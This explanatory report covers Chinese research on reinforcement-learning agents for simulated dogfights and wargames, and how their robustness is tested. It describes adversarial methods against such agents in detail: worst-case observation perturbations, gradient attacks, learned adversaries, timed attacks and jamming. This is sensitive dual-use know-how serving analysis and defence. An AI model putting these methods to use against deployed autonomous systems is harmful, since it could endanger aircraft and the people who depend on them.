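# Robustness testing of reinforcement-learning agents for air combat and command decisions in Chinese research

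## Learning agents for air combat and wargames

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent repeatedly observes a situation, acts, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent uses a neural network. Some agents fly simulated fighters against one another, and others command the pieces in computer wargames. Chinese universities, military academies and state institutes publish a good deal of research on these agents. A smaller part of it concerns robustness testing, in which researchers deliberately try to make a trained agent fail.

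Research on reinforcement learning for air combat is young. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*, Pierron and Lahire (2026) counted three Google Scholar entries for 2017 with both "reinforcement learning" and "air combat" in the title, and 48 for 2023.

### A dogfight agent, step by step

*Autonomous Maneuvering Decision-Making Method for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (Quan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained entirely in simulation to fly one unmanned aircraft against another at close range. The agent is a convenient example because it has all the standard components and few extras. Its developers work at the National University of Defense Technology, a military university in Changsha.

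The simulator gives the agent an observation of 27 numbers ten times a second. Seven describe the agent's own aircraft: three coordinates, speed, pitch, heading and remaining "health". Ten describe the opponent's position and velocity relative to the agent's, including the range and closing speed. Seven are angles, mostly between the flight paths and the line joining the two aircraft, and the last three repeat the agent's previous action. In training the numbers are exact, because the agent receives the true positions directly rather than through a radar or camera. This makes learning easier, but no real aircraft could have such exact information.

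The agent responds with an action of three numbers. One sets the acceleration along the flight path, up to 2 g. Another sets the load at right angles to the path, up to 6 g, which is what a pilot feels when pulling back on the stick. The last sets the roll angle, and with it the direction in which the path bends. The simulator then moves the aircraft according to a few equations for a point mass. The one for heading gives the rate of turn as

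ψ̇ = g · n · sin γ / (v · cos θ)

where g is gravity, n the load, γ the roll angle, v the speed and θ the pitch. In a level 6 g turn at 200 metres per second this comes to about 17 degrees a second, so the aircraft needs some eleven seconds to reverse course. The rule that turns 27 numbers into three, here a neural network with four layers, is the agent's policy.

After each action comes a reward. Much of it is a weighted sum of small terms that the agent collects at every step, for pointing at the opponent, getting behind it, closing on it, keeping to a sensible altitude, holding a firing position and staying out of the opponent's. The large payments come at the end: 200 for a win and up to 200 more for a quick one, minus 400 for a loss or a draw, minus 600 for running out of time or leaving the permitted airspace. Training pushes the policy towards the largest discounted total,

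r₀ + 0.99 r₁ + 0.99² r₂ + …

in which each later reward counts a little less. At ten decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37% of its face value, and one a minute away for about a quarter of one per cent. An agent that earned rewards only for victory would have almost nothing to learn from in the opening of a fight, which is one reason for the small terms.

Those reward terms have side effects, because the agent learns exactly the behavior they reward. With the first version of the reward, Quan and colleagues found that the two aircraft chased each other's tails in a stable circle. Larger rewards for position and closing speed broke the deadlock, but the agent then took heavy damage from enemy fire. They added a term for damage, found the agent too slow to aim in head-on passes, and added another term to address that.

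Each episode is one fight lasting at most 200 seconds. Each aircraft starts with 100 health points and loses some whenever its opponent has it inside a 15-degree cone at a suitable distance. Training ran for 50,000 episodes on a desktop computer. The method, Soft Actor-Critic, uses additional networks called critics to predict the total reward an action will bring. It shifts the policy towards actions with high predicted reward, with a bonus for varied choices. The policy's average reward levelled off after about 15,000 episodes.

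The researchers then froze the policy and flew 100 test fights from random starting positions. The opponent was a scripted program that searches several steps ahead through 27 stock manoeuvres. The agent won 87 fights, lost one and tied 12. Its win rate, the field's usual measure, was 87%, with a margin of error of almost seven points either way because there were only 100 fights.

### The geometry of a firing position

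Two of the angles in the observation recur throughout the air-combat literature because together they determine which aircraft threatens the other. The antenna train angle is the angle between the attacker's direction of flight and the line of sight to the target. It is zero when the attacker's nose points straight at the target. The aspect angle is the angle between the target's direction of flight and the same line of sight, extended beyond the target. It is zero when the attacker is directly behind the target, 90 degrees when the attacker is to the side, and 180 degrees when the target is flying straight at the attacker.

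An attacker needs a small antenna train angle and a small aspect angle. In a head-on pass, both aircraft have an antenna train angle near zero and an aspect angle near 180 degrees, so each can fire at the other. From directly astern, the attacker can aim just as well, and the target cannot shoot back.

Researchers turn this into different rules. *Interpreting Decision-Making Behavior in AI-Piloted Aircraft in Aerial Combat Scenarios* (2025), from a team at Southeast University and a national key laboratory in Nanjing, gives the attacker the advantage when the antenna train angle is below 30 degrees, the aspect angle is below 60 degrees and the distance is under one kilometre. An attacker that holds this position long enough wins. Quan and colleagues give their agent a bonus for an antenna train angle below 15 degrees, an aspect angle below 30 degrees and a distance between 500 and 1,200 metres.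 This difference alone means that win rates from different papers can't be compared directly, since a win under one rule may not be a win under the other.

### Within and beyond visual range

These angles matter most in dogfights within visual range, where aircraft manoeuvre for a shot with cannon or short-range missiles. Beyond visual range, the two sides find each other by radar and fire guided missiles across tens of kilometres, and they make fewer decisions, which are harder to reverse.

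*An Autonomous Decision-making Method for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides an engagement into stages by distance. At 120 km a fighter builds its picture of the situation, at 80 km it moves forward to attack, and at 65 km it assigns targets. It can then fire from outside 45 km and turn away, or take more risk by pressing on and firing from outside 30 km before breaking off. The learning agent gains 50 points for shooting the opponent down and loses 50 for being shot down. It gains 10 for a radar lock, loses 10 when the opponent gets a lock, and loses 5 for every missile it launches, to discourage waste.

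An agent for such combat does not usually move the control surfaces directly. In *BVR Sim*, an open simulator by Sun and Tan (2026), the agent picks a change of heading, altitude and speed every 0.4 seconds and chooses whether to fire, and a conventional flight controller flies the aircraft. The agent observes a table with a row of 40 numbers for each aircraft and missile.

### Wargames

In a computer wargame, an agent learns to make a commander's decisions rather than a pilot's. Two sides, each with a limited number of units such as tanks, infantry squads, artillery or aircraft, fight on a map that is often divided into hexagonal cells. Rules set how far each unit can move, what it can see and how likely its fire is to destroy a target, and a random draw decides the result of each shot. A side typically scores by holding key points, destroying enemy units and preserving its own.

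In a wargame, the agent takes the commander's place. It observes its own units, the score, the clock and whatever enemy units its side can see. Its action is a set of orders, such as moving one unit to a cell, holding another in place and firing with a third. One game is an episode, and the reward is usually based on the score. Hidden enemies, many units to command at once and long games make wargames harder to learn than a duel between two aircraft.

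### The Chinese laboratories and their results

Much of the Chinese air-combat work comes from Xi'an. Yang, Shan and Zhang (2025) published *Decision-making and confrontation in close-range air combat based on reinforcement learning* in the *Chinese Journal of Aeronautics*. Yang and Zhang are based at Northwestern Polytechnical University, an aerospace and defence school, and Shan belongs to a unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Lv's group and Tan work at Air Force Engineering University, also in Xi'an. The Chinese Flight Test Establishment, the aviation industry's test-flying centre, wrote *Recent Progress of AI-Based Intelligent Air-Confrontation Technology Test and Verification Framework* (2025) with Northwestern Polytechnical.

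Beihang University in Beijing has published research on close-range air-combat agents, including *Decision-Making Strategies for Close-Range Air Combat Based on Reinforcement Learning*. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation works on both air-combat and wargame agents.

Against other software, the better agents win most of their fights. Yang and colleagues trained theirs by self-play, against current or past copies of itself, on a detailed model of the F-16 that uses public aerodynamic data. It beat classical single-agent methods more than 90% of the time. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024) at the Institute of Automation combined expert rules with learning in *知识数据协同的多对手智能空中博弈策略设计*. Their agent fought teams of aircraft from a national air-game contest and won over 70% of its fights against 12 of the 16 best entries. These entries were a harder test than a scripted opponent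 because rival teams had built them and their styles varied.

There is less evidence of how agents perform against humans. Yang and colleagues also had people fight the agent using a three-dimensional flight display, and the agent won over 75% of the time on average. The abstract does not give the number of participants or identify them as pilots, so it is unclear how skilled they were. Janes, the defence publisher, relayed a *PLA Daily* account of a pilot named Fang, the winner of an air-combat exercise, who at first beat an AI opponent in simulation but eventually could not. The newspaper gave no details of the scenarios, so the account is hard to assess.

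Chinese researchers have held at least one dogfight between an AI and a human using real aircraft, which the South China Morning Post described in *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report*. An onboard AI flew one small fixed-wing drone, and a human on the ground flew another by remote control. The team stopped after about 90 seconds because the human could not shake off the AI. The underlying paper appears to be Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), *Air combat maneuver decision-making test based on deep reinforcement learning*, whose contact author and October 2022 submission date fit the newspaper's account. The test shows that the software can fly, but it is weak evidence about crewed fighters because it was a single fight and the remote pilot had neither the view nor the physical feel of a cockpit. By comparison, Smithsonian Magazine (2024)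 reported that the US Air Force and DARPA, the American defence research agency, had flown an AI-controlled X-62A, a modified F-16, against an F-16 with a human pilot.

The available evidence is public research, nearly all of it done in simulation, so such flights are exceptions. The Flight Test Establishment's review and the Nanjing paper both describe the field this way, and the review adds that certain algorithms adapt poorly to the electromagnetic conditions and extreme weather of a real battlefield. Pierron and Lahire point out that open research cannot simulate military radars faithfully because their performance is generally classified. Several of the best-known studies of missile combat use WUKONG, a simulator that outsiders cannot inspect. None of this research documents how the Chinese military tests the systems it fields, and the lack of published tests is not evidence that it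 runs none.

### Performance and robustness

The win rates above measure performance, meaning how often an agent beats the opponents its developers chose under the conditions they chose. Robustness is how much of that performance remains when someone deliberately changes the opponents or conditions.

A high score in training conditions does not guarantee robustness outside them. Sun and Tan trained a policy on the F-16 alone and then put it, without retraining, into four other aircraft with flight controllers adapted to each. It won 45.5% of its fights on average. Testers can also widen the range of opponents. Lv and colleagues used ten scripted opponents, of which three were inclined to attack, four were balanced and three were defensive. But any list that the makers draw up in advance will miss weaknesses they did not think of.

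Quan and colleagues repeated their 100 test fights with random errors in the 27 numbers. The agent won 87 fights with no errors, 85 with small errors and 84 with large ones, a drop that could be chance in samples of this size. The test was also mild, because the errors weren't chosen to do harm.

Harsher tests take two main forms. In an observation perturbation, the tester slightly changes what the agent observes but not the real situation, so the agent acts on false information. In an adversarial policy test, the tester does not alter the observations, but holds the policy of the agent under test (the victim) fixed and trains an opponent solely to make the victim lose.

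## False observations: random error and worst-case error

Slightly wrong observations may leave an agent's action unchanged or reverse it, depending on how large the errors are and whether they are random or chosen to mislead the agent. A rule much simpler than a neural network can illustrate the difference between random and deliberate errors.

Suppose an agent observes two numbers, x and y, and computes the score 4x + 3y. It turns left if the score exceeds 0.5 and right otherwise. The true values are x = 0.30 and y = −0.20, so the score is 1.20 − 0.60 = 0.60 and the agent turns left. A tester can shift each observed number by at most 0.02, a limit called the perturbation budget and written ε. To lower the score as far as possible, the tester reduces both numbers by 0.02. The score drops by 4 × 0.02 + 3 × 0.02 = 0.14, to 0.46, so the agent turns right every time the tester does this.

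Random errors within the same limits rarely have that effect. If a computer draws each shift independently and uniformly between −0.02 and 0.02, the decision flips only when the score drops by more than 0.10. Both shifts must then be negative and fairly large, which happens in 1 of 24 cases, or about 4%.

The gap between worst-case and random errors widens as the agent observes more numbers, because worst-case errors all shift the score in the same direction, while random ones mostly cancel. Quan and colleagues' dogfight agent observes 27 numbers. If a score weighted them equally, worst-case errors would shift it nine times as far as random errors typically do.

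### The state-adversarial model

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process, the standard formal model for this kind of test. Kong and colleagues applied it to a dogfight agent the same year.

An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states s, its actions a, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′, the reward R(s, a, s′) for that transition, and the discount factor γ, which was 0.99 for Quan and colleagues' agent. The state-adversarial version adds an adversary ν, which replaces the true state s with a false one, ν(s), and a set B(s) of the false states that the adversary may use. In most experiments B(s) contains every observation in which each component is within ε of its true value.

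The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on. For an agent with policy π facing the adversary ν, it satisfies

Ṽ(s) = Σₐ π(a | ν(s)) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′)]

The agent picks action a with probability π(a | ν(s)). The world then moves to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives the reward plus the discounted value of s′. The false state ν(s) appears only in the policy, while transitions and rewards depend on the true state s. Similarly, a faulty altimeter affects a flight only through the pilot's actions.

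*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from this that an agent acting on falsified observations behaves exactly like one that sees the truth but has a different policy. An adversary in effect picks a replacement policy from those it can reach within ε, and the worst-case value is what the agent earns under the worst of these. For a small task with a fixed policy, a computer can find that value by applying the equation repeatedly and choosing the most damaging false state each time. For a neural network with continuous observations, testers have to approximate it by attacking the agent.

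### How much the agent can lose

Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage. If V(s) is the value of a state without an attack and Ṽ*(s) its value under the worst adversary, then

max [V(s) − Ṽ*(s)] ≤ α · max D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

α = 2 [1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] · Rmax

The left side is the largest loss of value from any starting state. On the right, D is the total variation distance, which measures how much the policy's action probabilities change when it receives the false state ŝ instead of s. It is half the sum of the absolute differences, so it runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap. If a policy turns left with probability 0.9 on the true observation and 0.7 on a false one, D is 0.2. The maximum covers all states and all false observations that B(s) permits. Rmax is the largest reward, in absolute value, in a single step, and the term in γ accounts for the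 harm one wrong action can do in later steps.

In practice the limit is very loose. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times Rmax, but total discounted reward always lies between −100 and +100 times Rmax, so no agent can lose more than 200 times Rmax. The theorem is therefore informative only when the false observations change the action probabilities by about one percentage point or less. It is uninformative for the turn-left rule, because that policy switches outright from one action to the other and D jumps from 0 to 1.

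The theorem also holds in only one direction. A policy whose actions barely change cannot lose much performance, but large changes in its actions do not necessarily cause a large loss, since there are often two equally good ways round an obstacle.

Worst-case error has been more useful as a guide to training. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty that grows when small changes in the observation change the policy's actions. On a simulated humanoid that learns to run, the most damaging attack cut an ordinary agent's score from 5,271 to 884. An agent trained with the penalty scored 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the most damaging one.

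### Random noise, gradients and learned adversaries

The easiest test is to add random noise to the agent's observations. *Intercepting Unauthorized Aerial Robots in Controlled Airspace Using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a test of agents that chase intruding drones in simulation, using noise with a standard deviation of 25% of each observed value. One agent still caught its target. Passing such a test is evidence that an agent can cope with even strong noise, but random noise seldom produces the combination of errors that would do the most harm.

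A gradient attack looks for that combination directly. The usual one-step version is the fast gradient sign method, which Huang and colleagues first turned on reinforcement-learning agents in 2017, according to Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Attack, Defense and Related Security Analysis*. The perturbation is

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where x is the observation, θ the network's parameters, y the action the policy prefers, and J a loss that grows as the network moves away from y. The gradient gives the direction in which each component of x raises the loss. The sign function discards the size of that effect, so every component moves by the full ε. In the turn-left rule the score rises by 4 for each unit of x and by 3 for each unit of y, so a single step finds the worst case. A neural network is not a straight line, and testers often take many small steps, recomputing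 the gradient after each and staying within the budget. This is projected gradient descent.

Many policies output a probability distribution over continuous actions, such as steering angles. The usual attack draws one action from this distribution and tries to change it. In *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead aim the steps at the whole distribution, pushing it away from its original shape. This makes the agent less likely to choose a nearby action that works just as well. Their team spans several institutions, including the University of Hong Kong, Fudan and Tsinghua.

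The method was tested on a simulated racing car with ε = 0.1. The car's average reward fell from 26.0 to 20.0 when it had to reach a goal, from 42.1 to 33.4 when it had to drive in a circle, and from 9.1 to 5.4 when it had to press buttons. Under the one-step method, the rewards fell to 23.1, 40.9 and 7.5. The paper's headline figure is a reward drop 22% larger than the best rival attack's, not a 22% loss of reward. Much of that margin comes from the button task. Against ordinary agents, the margin over the best rival was about 6% for the goal, 5% for the circle and 45% for the buttons. That rival also worked on the whole distribution, but with a different measure of distance, so the results support working on the whole distribution more than they support this particular way of doing it.

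All of these attacks target the victim's current action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained an adversary to reduce the victim's later rewards as well. At each step the adversary observes the true state and outputs a shift, clipped to ±ε. The victim acts on the shifted observation, and the adversary receives the negative of the victim's reward. Since the victim's policy stays fixed, the adversary can treat the victim and simulator together as its environment. Training it is then an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, whose optimal solution is the worst adversary that B(s) allows. No random or gradient attack within the same budget can do more damage than that optimal adversary.

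In practice, attacks do much more damage when they account for long-run reward. In the group's 2020 experiments, a simulated two-legged walker scored 4,620 without an attack and 4,480 under random noise, with ε = 0.05. An attack that changed the walker's actions as much as possible at each step reduced the score to 4,469, about the same as the noise. An attack that used an estimate of long-run reward to choose the errors reduced it to 914. The walker could evidently recover from many large changes to its actions, as long as they didn't make it fall.

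*State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), by much the same team as the racing-car study, combined the two approaches. The gradient sets the direction of each error, and a small network trained to reduce the victim's total reward selects which components get the larger errors. With the published settings, the selected components move by three quarters of ε and the others by one quarter.

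The table compares scores on four simulated robots. The Ant and HalfCheetah scores come from the 2021 paper, whose gradient attack takes several steps and changes the victim's action as much as it can. The scores for Aliengo and ANYmal, both four-legged, come from the 2025 paper, whose gradient attack is the one-step method.

| Robot | ε | No attack | Random error | Gradient attack | Learned attack |
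|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | −660 |
| Aliengo | 0.025 | 0.941 | 0.927 | 0.819 | 0.622 |
| ANYmal | 0.1 | 1.141 | 1.128 | 0.947 | 0.714 |

The negative scores mean that the adversary made the robots move backwards. On Aliengo, random error reduced the reward by 1.5%, the one-step attack by 13% and the learned attack by 34%, although the learned attack used smaller errors than the one-step attack. The published loss for ANYmal is 45%, but that figure was calculated by dividing by Aliengo's score. The loss is 37% when calculated from ANYmal's own scores.

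A trained adversary only approximates the optimal one. Its training can go badly, and its strength depends on how carefully the tester tunes it. A low score under attack proves that the victim can do that badly, but a high score may only mean that the adversary was weak.

Smoothing the network would not fully remove the problem. The 2021 paper includes an example on a small grid with a target and some traps, where the agent uses an exact table of the best moves instead of a neural network. An adversary that could misreport the agent's position by only one cell repeatedly sent the agent into a trap. A policy that took earlier observations into account almost cancelled the effect, because a false position is easier to detect when the agent has a record of where it has just been.

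### When the errors come

In the turn-left example, random errors flip 4% of decisions. At ten decisions a second, that is about four wrong turns in ten seconds. They are scattered, and the next correct decision begins to repair each one. If the aircraft turns at 17 degrees a second, one wrong decision lasting a tenth of a second leaves it 3.4 degrees off its intended heading. If an adversary can keep the turn reversed for five seconds, the errors add up and the aircraft ends up about 170 degrees off.

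An attacker can also perturb observations only at important decisions. Chen and colleagues describe a method by Lin and colleagues that attacks only when the policy strongly prefers one action over the others, a sign that the choice is important. It did as much damage as attacking at every step, with fewer attacks. In a second method, Lin and colleagues used a series of perturbations to lure an agent to a state of the attacker's choosing. This worked about 70% of the time within 40 steps in games without random changes.

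He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to plan the whole sequence of errors. Their attacker, developed mainly at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It takes in the recent states, the victim's actions and its own earlier perturbations, so that each new error continues the previous ones. In the Atari game Breakout, an agent that normally scored 356 points scored 34 under the one-step gradient method and 7 under this attack. An earlier attack that also took future rewards into account cut that agent's score to 6, but an agent trained by a different algorithm still scored 34 under it, compared with 7 under the new attack. The methods differ in more than timing, so the scores don't show how much of the gain comes from linking the errors.

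Choosing when to attack doesn't always help. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) studies jamming, where the attacker blocks a signal instead of falsifying it and can transmit for only a limited time. On a simulated pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, a learned jammer started at once and needed slightly more time than one that jammed from the beginning. On a simulated quadrotor, the learned jammer waited one step, usually split its jamming into separate bursts, and crashed the aircraft every time. It needed 31 steps of jamming to reach the 95% mark, while jamming from the start needed more than 80. Whether timing matters seems to depend on how readily the system recovers between disturbances.

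### White-box and black-box access

Gradient attacks need the victim's network. He et al. call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the policy's structure and parameters, and black-box if it knows neither. Their black-box attacker can still train a substitute agent in the same environment. It then computes perturbations that fool the substitute and uses them on the victim.

Perturbations computed on a substitute agent are less effective against the victim than those computed on the victim itself, because the two agents' weak points only partly match. The Breakout agent scored 356 points without attack. The one-step method left it with 118 points in the black-box test instead of 34, and He and colleagues' attack left it with 28 instead of 7. Keeping the victim's model secret therefore gives some protection, though in this game the better attack still removed more than nine tenths of the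 score.

The learned adversary from 2021 falls between the two. It never uses the victim's parameters or gradients, but it has to run the victim repeatedly to learn what harms it. A laboratory testing its own agent can do this easily and also has white-box access. An enemy might have neither kind of access unless it captured a copy of the software.

### What ε means for a radar track

A budget of ε = 0.1 has no unit. Researchers usually rescale the components of an observation first, typically by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that one number applies to metres, degrees and metres per second. The 2020 robot experiments and those in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) did this. If the distance to the opponent had a standard deviation of 2 km in training, ε = 0.1 permits an error of 200 metres. If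 the same agent trained on longer-range fights, the same ε would permit a larger error, even with the same radar.

A radar generally measures distance more accurately than direction, and the same error in direction causes a larger position error the farther away the target is. An error of half a degree shifts the target's measured position sideways by about 87 metres at 10 km and 700 metres at 80 km.

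The numbers in a track are also related. Most of the numbers that Quan and colleagues' agent observes describe the same geometry, so an error in the opponent's measured position would change many of them consistently. A budget that applies to each number separately lets an attacker combine coordinates that put the opponent 1,000 metres away with a range of 800 metres. It even lets the attacker falsify the agent's record of its own previous action, which never passes through a sensor. Such a test therefore finds some failures that no radar error could cause.

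*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025), on keeping drones clear of one another, partly solves the problem of impossible observations. Its attack keeps every false observation within ε and moves it back into the set of valid ones. This excludes impossible values, but to exclude impossible combinations of values, the definition of a valid observation would have to include the geometry.

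Errors in a track are also correlated over time. A tracking filter blends each new measurement with earlier ones, so an error tends to drift, and the filter can reject sudden jumps. But the standard model allows the reported position to switch from 200 metres too near to 200 metres too far between two decisions a tenth of a second apart, which would make the target appear to move at 4 km a second.

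*Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023) narrows the model with a second limit, ε̄, on how much the error may change from one step to the next:

‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ ε̄

where pₜ is the error at step t. *TCRL* (2026) uses much the same constraint. Attacks under this limit still did notable damage to agents that researchers had trained to be robust. In principle an extra limit can only weaken the best possible attack. But it also leaves the attacker fewer options to search, and a good attack is then easier to find. For an air-combat agent, a tester would have to derive ε̄ from how fast a real track can drift.

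Imposing such errors on a flying aircraft would be very difficult. The attacker would need the network or a good substitute, a close estimate of what the agent is observing at that moment, enough computing speed to produce a new error for every decision, and a way to get the errors into the agent's input. Someone who had broken into the aircraft's software could alter the input, but could probably also change the agent's actions directly. A jammer outside the aircraft can shift a target's apparent distance by sending back delayed copies of the radar's pulses, but it cannot change the aircraft's readings of its own speed and pitch in this way, and it cannot set 27 numbers independently.

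### Are bounded attacks unrealistic?

These difficulties support a reasonable objection. If nobody can impose the perturbation, a policy that fails under it may never fail in use, and making the policy resist it can greatly reduce its performance when there is no attack. In the 2021 experiments, the penalty on changing actions cut the score on HalfCheetah without any attack by about half, from 7,117 to 3,632.

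Zhang and colleagues anticipated this objection in the 2020 paper, arguing that the adversary need not be an enemy and can stand for the worst case of ordinary measurement error. Their example is a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong satellite position and drives into a wall. Sensor errors are also not always random. A badly calibrated sensor that reads both x and y 0.02 too low flips the turn-left decision every time, exactly as the adversary does. Testing with random noise means assuming a particular pattern of error, whereas the worst case covers every pattern within ε, including those nobody thought of. This is a good argument for worst-case testing when testers know roughly how large their sensor errors are but not what form they take.

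Robust training also now lowers the agent's score without an attack by less than it used to. The 2021 group trained a HalfCheetah agent against a learned adversary, using both a memory and the penalty. It scored 6,157 without an attack and 4,806 under the most damaging one, while the ordinary agent scored 7,117 and −660.

The reply depends on a true lower limit, which an attack cannot establish because a stronger attack may always exist. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead describes a defence with a proven minimum expected total reward against any adversary that keeps its perturbations within a fixed overall budget.

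Even a proof of robustness covers only errors within the budget ε. A radar that loses its target or confuses two aircraft makes an error far larger than any ε in these experiments. Raising ε to include such cases doesn't help much, because errors that are too strong can make the task effectively unsolvable, as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. For an air-combat agent, it would make more sense to set each quantity's limit from the measured errors of its sensor, and to test lost and mistaken tracks separately.

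## Tests of a dogfight agent and a jamming agent

In July 2020, Kong, Zhou and colleagues at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an trained an air-combat agent to cope with sensor error (*UAV Autonomous Aerial Combat Maneuver Strategy Generation with Observation Error*). They objected that earlier learning agents all assumed exact observations. Using the state-adversarial model that Zhang and colleagues had introduced a few months earlier, they trained one dogfight agent with protection against false observations and one without, and compared the two in simulation. This early test used a small network and a single type of opponent.

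### The simulator and the agent

The team built its simulator on HARFANG 3D, a software framework for games and other multimedia. The simulator models each aircraft as a point with a mass of ten tonnes that flies at between 50 and 250 metres per second. The agent commands the load along the flight path, the load at right angles to it, and the roll angle, and the aircraft follows with a short lag, as real controls do. The stronger of the aircraft's two versions has 100,000 newtons of thrust and rolls at up to 140 degrees a second, and the weaker has 80,000 newtons and rolls at up to 110.

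The agent observes 14 numbers, seven each for its own aircraft and the opponent's: three coordinates, speed, pitch, roll and heading. Quan and colleagues' agent receives quantities such as range and closing speed, but this one has to work out the geometry from the two aircraft's coordinates. It also receives the opponent's roll angle, which a radar does not measure directly.

An aircraft wins by keeping its antenna train angle below 30 degrees and its aspect angle below 60 degrees for five decisions in a row. The simulator has no weapons, and the formula for a win sets no limit on distance, although the paper is about gun combat.

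An agent trained only on a reward of plus or minus one for holding that position did not converge, because the reward was too rare to learn from. Kong and colleagues therefore collected 500 fights flown by human players and used them to estimate what the players were trying to achieve. They turned this estimate into an extra reward that penalised large angles, distance and difference in speed. The weights were 0.515 for the antenna train angle and 0.416 for the aspect angle, but only 0.046 for distance and 0.023 for speed.

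In training, the agent fought a scripted program that chose among seven stock manoeuvres by looking four levels ahead. The team gave the agent the stronger aircraft so that the two would not settle into chasing each other's tails.

### Limiting how far the action can move

To protect the agent, the team penalized changes in its three commands during training, with the kind of penalty Zhang and colleagues used. They calculated the penalty with interval bound propagation, which computes a guaranteed range for a network's output from a range for each of its inputs.

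The turn-left rule from the previous section illustrates the first step. Its score is 4x + 3y, with x = 0.30 and y = −0.20. With an error budget of ε = 0.02, x lies between 0.28 and 0.32 and y between −0.22 and −0.18. The lowest possible score is 4 × 0.28 − 3 × 0.22 = 0.46, and the highest is 4 × 0.32 − 3 × 0.18 = 0.74. The threshold of 0.5 falls inside this range, so an error within the budget might reverse the turn.

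A neural network repeats this calculation layer by layer. If μ holds the midpoints of the ranges entering a layer and r their half-widths, the ranges leaving it have

μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| r

where W holds the layer's weights, b its constants, and |W| the same weights without their minus signs. Between layers, the network applies a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. That function never decreases, so the method simply applies it to both ends of each range. The whole calculation takes two matrix multiplications per layer, which is cheap enough to do at every training step.

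The range is safe but often too wide. Suppose two units in a layer both output x, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero, but the method treats the units as if they could vary independently, so for x between 0.28 and 0.32 it gives a range from −0.04 to 0.04. These overestimates can build up from layer to layer.

Kong and colleagues' penalty is the size of the final range:

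L = ‖u − l‖

Here l and u are the lower and upper limits on the three commands. If the ranges were 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6 wide, L would be √(0.09 + 0.04 + 0.36) = 0.7. No false observation within ε can move the commands further than L. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the critic's predicted reward minus κL, where κ sets the strength of the penalty. The team trained with ε = 0.1 and tried κ at 0.1, 1 and 10. A larger κ slowed training slightly but led to a higher final reward. The robustness tests still used the agent trained with κ = 1.

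The link to Zhang and colleagues' theorem is loose. The theorem bounds the loss of value by the change in action probabilities, but this policy always gives the same commands for the same observation. To apply the theorem, the paper assumes a little random noise in the commands, which makes the change in probabilities roughly proportional to the change in commands, but it reports no such noise in its tests. The penalty is also calculated for one decision at a time. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, group it with methods that ignore how errors build up over an episode.

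That October, the same group tried another approach in *Air combat autonomous maneuver decision for one-on-one within visual range engagement* (Kong, Zhou and colleagues, 2020). They started from a method that trains several agents together, which they noted tends to produce fragile policies that suit only one equilibrium between the players. They added a minimax module, which uses the gradient to approximate the worst nearby perturbation and trains the policy against it. The gradient can miss the worst perturbation, whereas interval bounds can exaggerate the harm an error could do. The abstract reports that the method was effective in simulations, but gives no win rates and no test with false observations.

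### The two robustness tests

The first test in the July paper varied the size of the observation errors, ε, from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.1. The team ran 1,000 fights at each setting from random starting positions. With no errors, both agents won about 80% of their fights, so the penalty did not measurably reduce the win rate. As ε rose, the unprotected agent's win rate fell gradually to about 40%, while the protected agent's stayed roughly stable. The paper shows the results as curves and gives no exact figures for the protected agent.

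In the second test, Kong and colleagues varied the opponent's search depth from 1 to 6, again running 1,000 fights per setting. At each decision the opponent considers its seven manoeuvres and the agent's possible replies, scores the resulting positions, and picks the manoeuvre whose worst outcome is best. If each level adds one aircraft's choice, the number of sequences to compare grows from 7 at depth 1 to 2,401 at depth 4 and 117,649 at depth 6. Both agents won less often as the depth increased, but the protected agent's win rate fell more slowly.

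The benefit against a deeper search is harder to explain than the benefit against sensor error, because the penalty concerns only errors in the observation. A stronger opponent may lead the agent into positions slightly unlike those in training, and a policy whose commands change gradually could handle these better. Part of the gap could also repeat the result of the first test, if the observation errors were still on. The paper does not state which value of ε applied while the opponent's depth varied. All six opponents use the same seven manoeuvres and the same scoring formula, so the test shows how the agents cope with a stronger version of a familiar opponent.

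### Random errors and missing settings

The theory behind the protected agent assumes an adversary that picks the most damaging false observation. Kong and colleagues note that errors could be random or antagonistic, but they state that they used random ones in their test. Their result therefore shows that the penalty helps against random error, which is useful but much weaker than robustness in the worst case.

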